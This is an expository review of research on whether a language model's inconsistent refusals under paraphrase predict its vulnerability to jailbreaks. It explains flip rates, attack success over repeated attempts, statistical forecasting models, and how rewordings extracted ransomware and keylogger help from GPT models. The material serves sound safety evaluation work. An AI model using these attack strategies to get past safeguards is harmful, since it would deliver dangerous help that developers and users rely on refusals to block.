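# Does Inconsistent Behaviour Under Paraphrase Predict a Language Model's Vulnerability to Attack?

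## The question and how its two sides are measured

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse requests for harmful help. But a trained model may still refuse a request in one wording and carry it out in another. People who want harmful help, or who want to turn a model against its own user, can design prompts to exploit such weaknesses. Counting how often a model changes its answer when someone rephrases a request takes much less work than finding out how well the model withstands deliberate attack.

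For example, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked OpenAI's model o3 how to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered in full when the prompt read like a technical exercise, but refused a blunter prompt for the same information. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models 370 harmful requests in five forms each: the English original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused some forms but not others for 38.6% of the requests, and two of OpenAI's GPT models did so for 15 to 18%.

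The hypothesis is that models whose refusals change easily under paraphrasing are also the ones that attacks break most often. There is good reason to expect this. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as "a failure of invariance", in which changes to the surface of a prompt move the model away from refusal even though the harmful intent stays the same. A paraphrase test checks for a milder form of the same failure. But attack prompts differ from ordinary paraphrases. They may come from a long search and be full of text that nobody would write by accident, so a model that refuses consistently under casual rewording could still comply with them.

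### Refusals and attacks

Here, a request is what the user is asking for, however it is worded, and a prompt is one particular wording of it. Refusal training has to teach a model about requests through prompts. As Yuan and colleagues describe the method behind o3, a reasoning model is first given the written safety policy and answers safety-related prompts. A second model filters out answers that break the policy. Developers then train the new model to produce the remaining answers without being given the policy, and finally use reinforcement learning to reward it for refusing correctly. The model thus learns to make a yes-or-no judgement about the user's intent, which it must infer from the wording, and Yuan and colleagues blame this for o3's brittleness.

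For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so that a plainly unsafe answer scores zero but a general, harmless one can still score well. A model trained this way will often give a response between refusing and complying. This complicates measurement, because the judge, meaning the model or person that labels each response, has to decide whether to count such a response as a refusal or as compliance.

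A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model carry out a request it would otherwise refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in role-play or an encoding. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or a file, to divert it from its user's task. The hidden instructions may not ask for anything a model would normally refuse, so prompt injection is less closely tied to refusal. Its success is also harder to define than a jailbreak's. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, point to WASP, a test of web-browsing agents that records separately whether the attacker diverted the agent and whether the agent then completed the attacker's goal.

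Thorough testing against such attacks often takes thousands of adversarial prompts, as Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) point out in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. Testers must start again for every new configuration, even if only the developer's standing instructions to the model have changed. Optimised attacks, which use feedback to search for a prompt that works, also require running all the prompts that fail along the way. Testing a few dozen rephrasings takes very little computation by comparison.

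### Measuring inconsistency

Inconsistency is variation in whether a model refuses the same request when only the wording, format, language or random sampling changes. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so even an identical prompt can produce different responses. The compliance rate is the share of responses to a harmful request that carry it out.

The simplest measure of inconsistency is the flip rate, the share of requests on which the model's decision changes at least once across the variants tested. Another is the range, the gap in compliance rate between the best and worst wordings. Majority agreement is the share of responses to a request that match the most common decision. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, calls this the Safety Stability Index and computes it over three labels (refuse, partial, comply), so it runs from one third to 1.

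A response scores 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses. If the probability of compliance is p, the average score is also p. Since 0 and 1 equal their own squares, the average squared score is p too, so the variance is p − p², or p(1−p). The variance is highest, at 0.25, when the model is as likely to comply as to refuse. Twice the variance is the probability that two independent responses disagree.

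For a request with compliance rate p and k independent tries, the chance of seeing at least one flip is 1 − pᵏ − (1−p)ᵏ. The measures then compare as follows:

| Compliance rate p | Variance p(1−p) | Long-run majority agreement | Chance of a flip in 5 tries | Chance of a flip in 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 95% | 23% | 72% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 94% | over 99% |
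| 95% | 0.0475 | 95% | 23% | 72% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

An inconsistency score means little without the compliance rate, because no measure of inconsistency can distinguish a model that always refuses from one that always complies. Both score zero, although the first has perfect safeguards and the second has none. Likewise, a model that complies once in twenty tries scores the same as one that refuses once in twenty.

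Another defect of the flip rate is that it grows with the number of variants. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took 65 harmful prompts that GPT-4o had refused and rewrote each in 25 ways. (Despite the paper's title, these were harmful requests from the user, not hidden instructions.) GPT-4o complied at least partly with only 4.4% of the rewrites, yet 27.7% of the original prompts had at least one rewrite that got through. How large the problem looks depends on which figure is used, and the two together are more informative than either alone. If every prompt had the same 4.4% chance on each independent try, about two thirds of them would have flipped, so the weakness must be concentrated in a minority of requests.

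The range of refusal rates across forms, by contrast, understates inconsistency, because flips on different requests can cancel out. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate varied by only 13 points across the five forms, from 58.6% to 71.6%, although the model changed its decision on 38.6% of requests.

### Measuring attack success

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful response. The name is slightly misleading because an ASR counts the attacker's goals, not individual attempts, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A request on which 1 attempt in 50 succeeds can therefore count as much as one on which all 50 do. ASR@N states the number of attempts allowed, and is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

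An ASR therefore depends on the whole test, including the choice of requests, as well as on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a published jailbreak study and found only one that a model would clearly break OpenAI's policy by answering. A high ASR on requests like these is little evidence that a model is unsafe.

The choice of attack and the number of attempts also matter, and their effects are hard to separate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a comparison in which one attack scored 89% with 392 responses per request to choose from, while another scored 31% with only one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) deliberately reversed such a ranking in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. Against the small open model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request beat an attack built on nested fiction by 32 percentage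 points. When they cut the rewriting attack to a single line of search and allowed both attacks at most five responses per request, the rewriting attack lost by 50 points.

The choice of judge can affect the measured ASR most of all. Nguyen and colleagues scored one translation attack at 96.0% with a judge that looks for refusal phrases and at 2.7% with a language model that grades the content. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) lowered ASRs by 12 to 24 points by requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one.

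An ASR also needs a baseline for comparison. Maple and colleagues run each request both plainly and under attack, and subtract the share of safe responses under attack from the share without it. Across eight open-weight systems (models whose parameters anyone can download), the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, but three of the eight gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They suggest several explanations, including that the style of a jailbreak may trigger a refusal whatever the request inside. They conclude that ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks are "related but separate system properties".

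### Models, requests and attacks

Correlation measures whether inconsistency goes along with attack success. A linear correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. A rank correlation uses the same scale but ignores the distances between values and measures how similarly the two quantities order the items. Someone choosing the safer of two models needs only the order, while someone estimating an attack success rate without running the attack also needs the distances.

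It makes a great difference what the items are. "Does inconsistency predict vulnerability?" can mean any of these:

- Which models are vulnerable? The items are models, and the hope is that the less consistent ones have higher ASRs.
- Which requests will fall? The items are requests to one model, and the hope is that attacks succeed on the requests where its refusals already waver.
- Which attacks will work? The items are attacks, and the hope is that a model whose refusals weaken in translation, say, will fall to attacks that use translation.

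Comparing requests within a model should not be confused with comparing models, because the two can give opposite results. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each. Within every model, the requests with steadier decisions had lower compliance rates (rank correlations of −0.47 to −0.70). Across models, however, the steadiest, Gemma 3 12B, refused least often, at 78.5%, while Qwen3 8B refused most often, at 92.5%, and tied for the least steady. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, and Larsen measured compliance with plain requests, not attacks.

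An attacker who knows that a model is inconsistent still doesn't know which rewording to try. Zhou and colleagues compared each of their four rewordings with the original wording on each of five models. Only 6 of the 20 comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference, and in 5 of those the model complied with harmful requests less often after the rewording.

Inconsistency can be measured on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and Zhou and colleagues found it just as sensitive to wording. Rewording produced new refusals on 6 to 18% of harmless prompts, compared with new harmful answers on 5 to 13% of harmful requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) introduces a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts in clusters of paraphrases. Its results suggest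 that models with similar refusal rates can differ in how consistently they refuse. Two Mistral models refused 4.65% and 4.81% of the time, but 41% of one model's refusals clashed sharply with nearby prompts it had accepted, compared with 21% of the other's. The clash was measured by a score computed from each model's internal representations and word probabilities.

Wording also has a large effect on ordinary tasks that don't involve refusal, such as answering questions or classifying text. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 measurement by Cao and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. This sensitivity may not predict unsafe behaviour, because a model could answer an oddly formatted question wrongly and still refuse every dangerous one. If it did predict unsafe behaviour, testers could leave harmful material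 out of the test.

### What would count as success

Finding that inconsistent models have higher ASRs would settle very little on its own. Models with safety training usually comply with well under half of harmful requests. When the compliance rate p is below one half, p(1−p) rises with p, so a more compliant model will tend to look more inconsistent as a matter of arithmetic. The models tested by Zhou and colleagues fit this pattern. The Gemini and DeepSeek models gave harmful answers to 15 to 19% of the original prompts and answered inconsistently on 23 to 39% of requests, while the GPT models gave harmful answers to 5 to 8% and answered inconsistently on 15 to 18%. If attacks then succeeded more often against the Gemini and DeepSeek models, that could have been predicted from their rates of harmful answers to the original prompts alone.

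Direct prompting means sending a model a harmful request in plain words, with no attack applied. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) ran six attacks on 33 models with under ten billion parameters and reports that direct prompting is a strong baseline for ranking models by robustness when testers use more than 50 prompts. An inconsistency measure is therefore worth using only if it improves on the rate at which models comply with direct prompts.

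For a single request with a known compliance rate p, inconsistency adds no information, because the variance p(1−p) depends only on p. For a whole model, it can add information. A model that complies with 10% of harmful prompts on average may have a 10% chance of complying with each request, in which case the variance per request is 0.09. Or it may always comply with one request in ten and always refuse the rest, in which case the variance per request is zero. In general, if P is the average compliance rate, P(1−P) equals the average variance within requests plus the variance of p between requests. The average compliance rate determines this sum but not how it is divided between the two terms. An inconsistency measure captures that division, which matters to an attacker who can try again.

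The test is to predict the ASRs of models not used to fit the predictor, once from the compliance rate alone and once with inconsistency added, and see whether the error shrinks. Helm and colleagues made a similar comparison for a different predictor, the similarity between a new model's responses and those of models already tested. They fitted it on 50 models, predicted the ASRs of 29 others, and repeated this over 200 random splits. With five test prompts per model, a combined predictor that included similarity had an average error of 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a standard test-scoring method that used only which of the five prompts had succeeded. Both methods used the same five prompts. A fair test of inconsistency must also give both predictors the same number of prompts, because a tester who can send 25 rewordings of one request could send 25 different requests instead.

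## What probability theory predicts when an attacker can keep trying

An attacker can keep rewording the same harmful request and needs only one harmful answer. A model that refuses almost every time may therefore give little protection against a patient attacker. If the attempts are independent, probability theory gives the exact relation between success on one attempt and success over many, and inconsistency is part of that relation.

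### From one attempt to many

Let p be the probability that a single attempt on a given request succeeds. N independent attempts all fail with probability (1−p)ᴺ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1−p)ᴺ. A 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. ASR@N is the average of this quantity over all the requests in a test:

ASR@N = average over requests of [1 − (1−p)ᴺ]

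When N = 1, ASR@N is the average compliance rate. When N = 2, each request's chance of success is 1 − (1−p)², which equals p + p(1−p). A second attempt therefore raises the attacker's average success rate, from ASR@1 to ASR@2, by the average of p(1−p), which is the variance within requests and the measure of inconsistency.

As the number of attempts N grows, differences in p stop mattering among requests where p is well above zero. An attacker with 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed whether p is 5% or 50%, but has only a 1% chance of success if p is 0.01%. The outcome of a long attack therefore depends mainly on how many requests have a p close to zero.

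More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, so a large N needs a much more accurate judge than a small one. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals as harmful, a model that never complies will appear to have an ASR@100 of 63%. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to the small open model Llama 2-7B without any jailbreak. With one response per request, neither their refusal-phrase judge nor their language-model grader counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, the refusal-phrase judge counted a success on all 50 requests and the grader on half of them. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

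### Three models with the same compliance rate

Calculating ASR@N requires knowing how p is distributed across requests. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that p follows a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α+β). When both parameters are small, most requests have a p near 0 or 1, and when both are large, most have a p near the average. They also assume that every attempt on a request is an independent draw with the same p. An attempt includes the attacker's choice of wording, the model's response and the judge's verdict.

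Under these assumptions there is an exact formula:

ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(α+β) · Γ(β+N)] / [Γ(β) · Γ(α+β+N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N the formula is close to a simpler one:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

This is a power law. Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts multiplies the share of requests that have not yet succeeded by 10^(−α), so α alone determines how quickly that share falls. A tenfold increase leaves 40% of those requests still unsuccessful if α is 0.4, and 91% if α is 0.04.

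Consider three imaginary models that all comply with 9.1% of harmful prompts on a single attempt:

| Distribution of p | ASR@1 | Average variance within requests | ASR@2 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.04, 0.4) | 9.1% | 0.025 | 11.6% | 17% | 25% | 31% |
| Beta(0.4, 4) | 9.1% | 0.067 | 15.8% | 41% | 74% | 89% |
| Beta(4, 40) | 9.1% | 0.081 | 17.2% | 58% | 99% | over 99.9% |

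A test that sends each request once can't distinguish these models. But an attacker with 1,000 attempts per request succeeds on fewer than a third of requests to the Beta(0.04, 0.4) model and on nearly all requests to the Beta(4, 40) model.

The Beta(0.04, 0.4) model is consistent. It complies more than half the time with about 8% of requests, and for more than half of requests its chance of complying is below one in a million. The Beta(4, 40) model's chance of complying is usually within a few percentage points of 9%, so it refuses almost any request most of the time but occasionally complies.

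The gap comes from diminishing returns. If p for some request rises from 0 to 10%, the attacker's chance of success within 1,000 attempts rises from zero to nearly 100%. A further rise in p to 100% adds almost nothing. So for a fixed average p, a persistent attacker does worst when the model concentrates its compliance in a few requests, and best when it spreads its compliance evenly over all of them. (1 − (1−p)ᴺ is a concave function of p, so by Jensen's inequality any spread in p between requests lowers the attacker's average chance of success.) Less spread between requests means more inconsistency within them, because the two variances add up to a total, here 0.083, that depends only on the average p.

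This supports the hypothesis that inconsistent models are more vulnerable, but only with the compliance rate held fixed. Even then, average inconsistency doesn't determine vulnerability outside the Beta family. Suppose one model has p = 20% on half of its requests and p = 0 on the rest, while another has p = 30% on a fifth of its requests and p = 5% on the others. Both comply 10% of the time on average and have an average variance within requests of 0.08, so they have the same ASR@2. But ASR@1000 is 50% for the first model and nearly 100% for the second, because half of the first model's requests never succeed. That share can't be inferred from the averages.

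### Forecasts from a hundred attempts

Feng and colleagues tested their formula on 159 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench collection. They used three attacks: random changes to letters and capitalisation, a model trained to append adversarial text to requests, and a reasoning model trained to rewrite requests. The targets were GPT-4.1-mini and the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three attacks, two targets and two judges made twelve combinations. For each combination, they ran 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000, then tried to forecast it from a random 100 of those attempts.

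Their best method estimates α from the number of successes on each request, then projects the observed ASR@100 forward with the power law. Its forecasts of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that takes each request's observed success rate as its true p. The baseline fails because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. If p is 1 in 500, the attacker has an 86% chance of success within 1,000 attempts. For an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that changed letters at random, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6% by HarmBench's own judge. The baseline predicted 77.2% and the Beta method predicted 89.4%.

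Much smaller samples were sometimes enough to forecast success over fewer attempts. Feng and colleagues used ten attempts per request to forecast an ASR@50 of 93.1% for the rewriting attack on GPT-4.1-mini. The true figure was 93.3%, and the baseline forecast was 70.6%.

The ranking of attacks can change as N grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the model that writes adversarial text succeeded more often than random letter changes on a single attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the adversarial text. In the fitted distributions, the adversarial text has a higher average success rate per attempt (about 27%, compared with 15%) but a lower α (0.16, compared with 0.37). The ranking changes because the adversarial text works very well on some requests and almost never on others, while random letter changes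 have a modest chance on most.

The ranking of models can reverse in the same way. Under random letter changes, the fitted parameters imply that a single attempt succeeds about 5% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 15% against GPT-4.1-mini. Yet at 1,000 attempts, Llama's ASR was 97.6%, higher than GPT-4.1-mini's 92.6%. Under the other judge, the two rates were almost equal, at 88.0% and 88.6%. Llama also had the lower average variance within requests, about 0.048 compared with 0.090, so ranking the two models by raw inconsistency would have made Llama look safer.

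Inconsistency ranks the two models correctly if it is expressed as a share of the total variance P(1−P), where P is the average compliance rate. In the Beta model this share is (α+β)/(α+β+1). It is 94% for Llama and 72% for GPT-4.1-mini, so nearly all of Llama's variation lies within requests and few requests are reliably safe. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but this share looks like a better measure of inconsistency than the raw variance.

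The Beta assumption passed a test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, too many requests had success rates near 0 or 1. The fitted values of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, so the two extreme models in the table above fall outside the range Feng and colleagues observed.

A more serious problem is that a Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted ASR always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues offer a version in which a fraction π of requests is unbreakable and the ASR levels off at 1 − π. But 100 failures in a row are likely both for an unbreakable request and for one with p of 1 in 100,000, so they do little to distinguish the two. The distinction has little effect on a forecast for 1,000 attempts but greatly changes one for a million.

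### Where the power law comes from

On any single request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially, which is far faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how a slow power law can still arise across many requests, using data from an attack by Hughes and colleagues that perturbs prompts at random. The exponential rate differs from request to request. After many attempts, the average across requests reflects only those with very small p, and requests with even smaller p come to dominate it as the attack succeeds on the others.

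Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts falls as a power law, N^(−b), if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A Beta distribution has this shape near zero, with b equal to α. Llama 3 8B was the exception in the data, since its ASR rose faster than any power law. The attack broke every request within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise.

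Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why fitting a straight line to a short attack's results on logarithmic axes and extending it gives unreliable predictions. The points on the line come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. A large group of easy requests can also hide a small group of hard ones, whose failure rate falls slowly and dominates the curve only at numbers of attempts nobody has sampled. The researchers fit a Beta distribution to the counts of successes and use most of their attempts on the requests that have not yet succeeded, because distinguishing a p of 25% from one of 75% barely helps predict long-run results.

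### Rewording a request and asking again

Feng and colleagues combine the effects of wording and of random sampling in a single p. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates them with a model borrowed from physics, in which a harmful answer is like a particle that escapes over a barrier. For one variant of one request, the probability of a harmful answer is

p = e^(−A − h/T)

with a maximum of 1. A is the request's baseline safety, which is the same however the attacker words it. The extra barrier h has a random height, drawn afresh for each variant, and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Requests differ in A and in how high their extra barriers tend to be. A request whose extra barriers are mostly low is more susceptible to rewording. Five numbers describe a whole model: the average and the spread of baseline safety, the average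 and the spread of susceptibility, and the correlation between the two.

If the attacker tries N variants and samples M responses to each, the success rate is

ASR@(N, M) = average over requests of {1 − [average over variants of (1−p)ᴹ]ᴺ}

When M is 1, the inner average is 1 minus the request's average p, so variation in p across variants drops out of the formula. Suppose every wording of one request succeeds 10% of the time, while for a second request one wording in ten always succeeds and the others never do. An attacker who tries ten random wordings once each has a 65% chance of success on either request. An attacker who picks one random wording and samples it ten times has a 65% chance on the first request but only a 10% chance on the second.

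A paraphrase test that samples each wording once can't show whether wording or chance caused a flip. That distinction matters against an attacker who repeats a fixed prompt, but not against one who also uses each wording once, whose chance of success depends only on the request's average rate across wordings. Biroli shows that, for the same number of responses, fresh variants are always at least as good for the attacker as repeats, and that repeats are worthwhile only when they are easier to produce.

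Biroli fitted the model to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it had similar overall barriers, so they resisted a single random attempt about equally well, but for different reasons. Without the extra barrier, Llama would comply with a typical request about 60% of the time and Gemma about 7%. Llama's refusals depend on most variants meeting a high extra barrier, while Gemma's depend on baseline safety and vary less with the variant. A wording-sensitivity test would therefore give very different results for these two models.

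Biroli made most of the variants in these experiments by adding random noise to the numerical vectors that represent the prompt inside the model, which an ordinary user can't do. None of the variants were paraphrases. A check with scrambled characters on one model supported the same form of law but gave different numbers. The numbers also changed with the amount of noise, which Biroli had set separately for each model. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, roughly tripling the noise cut the overall barrier from 6.8 to 3.2. Susceptibility to rewording therefore depends on both the model and the attack, and a test based on one kind of rewording may not apply to another.

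Biroli also disputes the power law. In the barrier model, the logarithm of a request's average rate follows a bell curve, which puts fewer requests near zero than a Beta distribution does. The exponent should therefore rise slowly with N instead of staying fixed. In an attack with 10,000 variants per request, it rose from 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 at a few hundred attempts. Halder and colleagues (2026) had reported that the power law is eventually replaced by exponential decline. Biroli attributes this to the small test set. With only 400 requests, the hardest one eventually determines the curve, and the probability that a single request withstands every attempt falls exponentially with N.

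The barrier model was fitted on up to 100 variants and extrapolated to 10,000. On two Qwen models, it estimated the share of requests for which no attempt had yet succeeded to within a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. On the smaller Qwen model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and differed in accuracy only once fewer than one request in a thousand remained. Either would therefore work there for estimating ASR to the nearest percentage point. The choice matters more for predicting how many attempts the hardest requests will withstand.

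These results depend on judges whose labels often differed from people's. In a blind audit, human reviewers agreed that only 14% of the answers flagged by Biroli's main judge on the smaller Qwen model were harmful. For the stricter HarmBench judge, the figure was 79%. The barrier model still forecast better than the Beta model with HarmBench's labels, and with labels that required both judges to agree, so its advantage doesn't seem to come from the main judge's leniency.

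The two accounts agree on how variation between requests affects an attacker, which is the point that matters most for inconsistency. In Biroli's model too, when barriers vary widely between requests, the attacker has more early successes but takes far longer to succeed on a few requests, whereas when barriers vary little, the attacker succeeds on all of them at about the same time.

### The most effective prompt among thousands

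ASR@N measures how many requests eventually succeed when an attacker keeps trying. Developers may also want to know how bad the worst prompt will be among the huge number that users send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this from a small test set. It measures each prompt's probability of success instead of recording whether the prompt worked. Even a prompt that appears to fail usually has some small chance of success, and the highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of prompts grows.

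The method comes from extreme-value theory, the mathematics used to estimate floods larger than any on record. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a nearly straight line at the highest scores. They fit that line and extend it to estimate, for example, the highest score among 10,000 prompts from a test of 100.

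They tried this on two Claude models and the base models Anthropic had trained them from, using prompts meant to elicit information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the probability of success for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. That is too imprecise to certify a model as safe but good enough to warn of a problem that testing has not yet revealed. In most of these experiments, success meant producing one specific sentence, whose probability takes little computation to find. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts about whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time were correct.

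The study's baseline is directly relevant to consistency tests because it relied on the model's typical behaviour and overall variability. It fitted a bell curve to all the scores, using their average and standard deviation. Overall variability was a poor guide to the few prompts that matter most. The baseline underestimated the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. In forecasts of the share of prompts that would exceed a given success rate, the baseline was typically wrong by a factor of several thousand or more, and the extreme-value method by a factor of six or seven.

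The extreme-value method bases its whole forecast on ten prompts, so a different test set may give a different line. It also assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts.

### Random errors and deliberate search

Researchers had studied a similar problem in image classifiers some years earlier. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. Classifiers also make mistakes on images with random noise, and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the two failures have a common cause.

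The argument starts with a classifier whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. If noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value causes an error with probability μ, the nearest error is at a distance of −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) from the original image. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so an error rate of 1% corresponds to −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. An image in the CIFAR-10 collection has 3,072 values, so the noise moves it a total distance of about 5.5. Random noise of that size causes an error only 1% of the time, but a change in the right direction can be more than 20 times smaller and always cause one.

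Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several networks, most were about as far away as the flat model predicted. A theorem also shows that for any classifier with error rate μ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The median distance to an error is greatest when the boundary is flat. In this setting, inconsistency under random changes therefore implies vulnerability to deliberate ones.

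Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned the relation into a defence. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classify each copy, and return the most common label. With two possible labels, if the winning label has probability p_A under the noise, no change smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) can alter the result. The guarantee is therefore stronger when the classifier is more consistent under noise. For σ = 0.5, the guaranteed distance is 0.64 if p_A is 90% and 1.16 if it is 99%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they certified correct answers for 49% of images against changes of size up to 0.5.

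Some of this carries over to text. If a random rewording ever obtains a harmful answer, a working prompt exists, and a search may find it sooner than random rewording would. Language models may also have something like a distance to the boundary. Biroli could partly predict how likely a perturbed prompt was to succeed from the model's internal representation of it, before the model had written anything. A linear formula explained 69% of the variation.

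The guarantees don't carry over to language models because they depend on the geometry of Gaussian noise and on attacks that make small numerical changes. Text changes in discrete steps, and a jailbreak can be long and look nothing like the original request. No theorem connects the flip rate over a few dozen paraphrases to how far away the nearest successful jailbreak is. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee also applies only to the system that takes the vote, so it doesn't protect a chatbot that normally gives a single response, even if most of its responses would have agreed.

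The formulas for repeated attempts don't apply to optimised attacks, because they assume that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is fixed. An optimised attack's chance of success changes as it uses feedback from failed attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive jailbreaking from their method for this reason, and Biroli excludes attacks that refine a prompt step by step. If p is one in a million, random attempts would need about 700,000 tries for an even chance of success. A search with useful feedback might need a few hundred, or it might get stuck and find nothing. Jones and colleagues warn that optimisation can miss failures that exist and can find others too rare to occur in ordinary use. A model's behaviour under random rewording therefore sets no upper limit on what an optimised attack can achieve.

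## How much refusals vary, and how much of that is measurement error

The formulas for repeated attacks treat p, the chance that a model complies, as a known number, but testers must estimate it from responses that a judge has labelled. A model may seem to change its decision because random sampling produced different words, because the judge mislabelled a response, or because a supposed paraphrase changed the request. Published flip rates for chat models on harmful requests mostly lie between 15% and 40%, and part of that comes from how testers measure them.

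### Repeating the same prompt

Larsen ran the simplest kind of experiment, which repeats each request with identical wording. It used 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose developer made none of the four models, labelled all 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. A request counts as flipped if its responses received more than one label.

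| Model | Flip rate, 5 responses at temperature 0 | Flip rate, 5 responses at temperature 1 | Flip rate, all 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the likeliest next word, its response to the same request can change between runs. Graphics processors can round numbers slightly differently each time, and a tiny difference can change a word and everything after it. Llama gave exactly the same text in all five runs for 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%.

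Most of the flips were occasional exceptions to a clear majority. Only 7 to 12% of requests, depending on the model, had fewer than 16 of their 20 responses under the same label. Larsen calls these requests unstable, and many of them asked for copyrighted text. Larsen identified 112 copyright requests by keyword, and 89% of them were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking, 20% of those about misinformation and none of the 15 about self-harm. The compliance rate on copyright requests was 46%, close to the 50% at which p(1−p) is highest.

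A model's flip rate therefore depends heavily on which requests the test contains. On this test set, it partly measures how a model handles copyright, which may have little to do with how well it resists an attacker who wants help with a weapon.

### Rewording requests that a model had refused

Heverin tested GPT-4.1 as well as GPT-4o, using 25 rewordings of each refused prompt. GPT-4.1 complied at least partly with 5.3% of the rewordings, and with at least one rewording for 31.8% of its 66 original prompts. Both figures are slightly higher than GPT-4o's. Heverin labelled the responses by hand, so none of this variation comes from an automated judge.

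The material requested affected success far more than the style of rewording did. For ransomware-related text, such as a ransom note, 16% of rewordings succeeded against GPT-4o and 24% against GPT-4.1. For keylogger code, which records what someone types, 6.7% and 9.3% succeeded. No rewording obtained malware code from either model. Success rates differed reliably among the five styles of rewording, but the effect was weak, with Cramér's V values of 0.08 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

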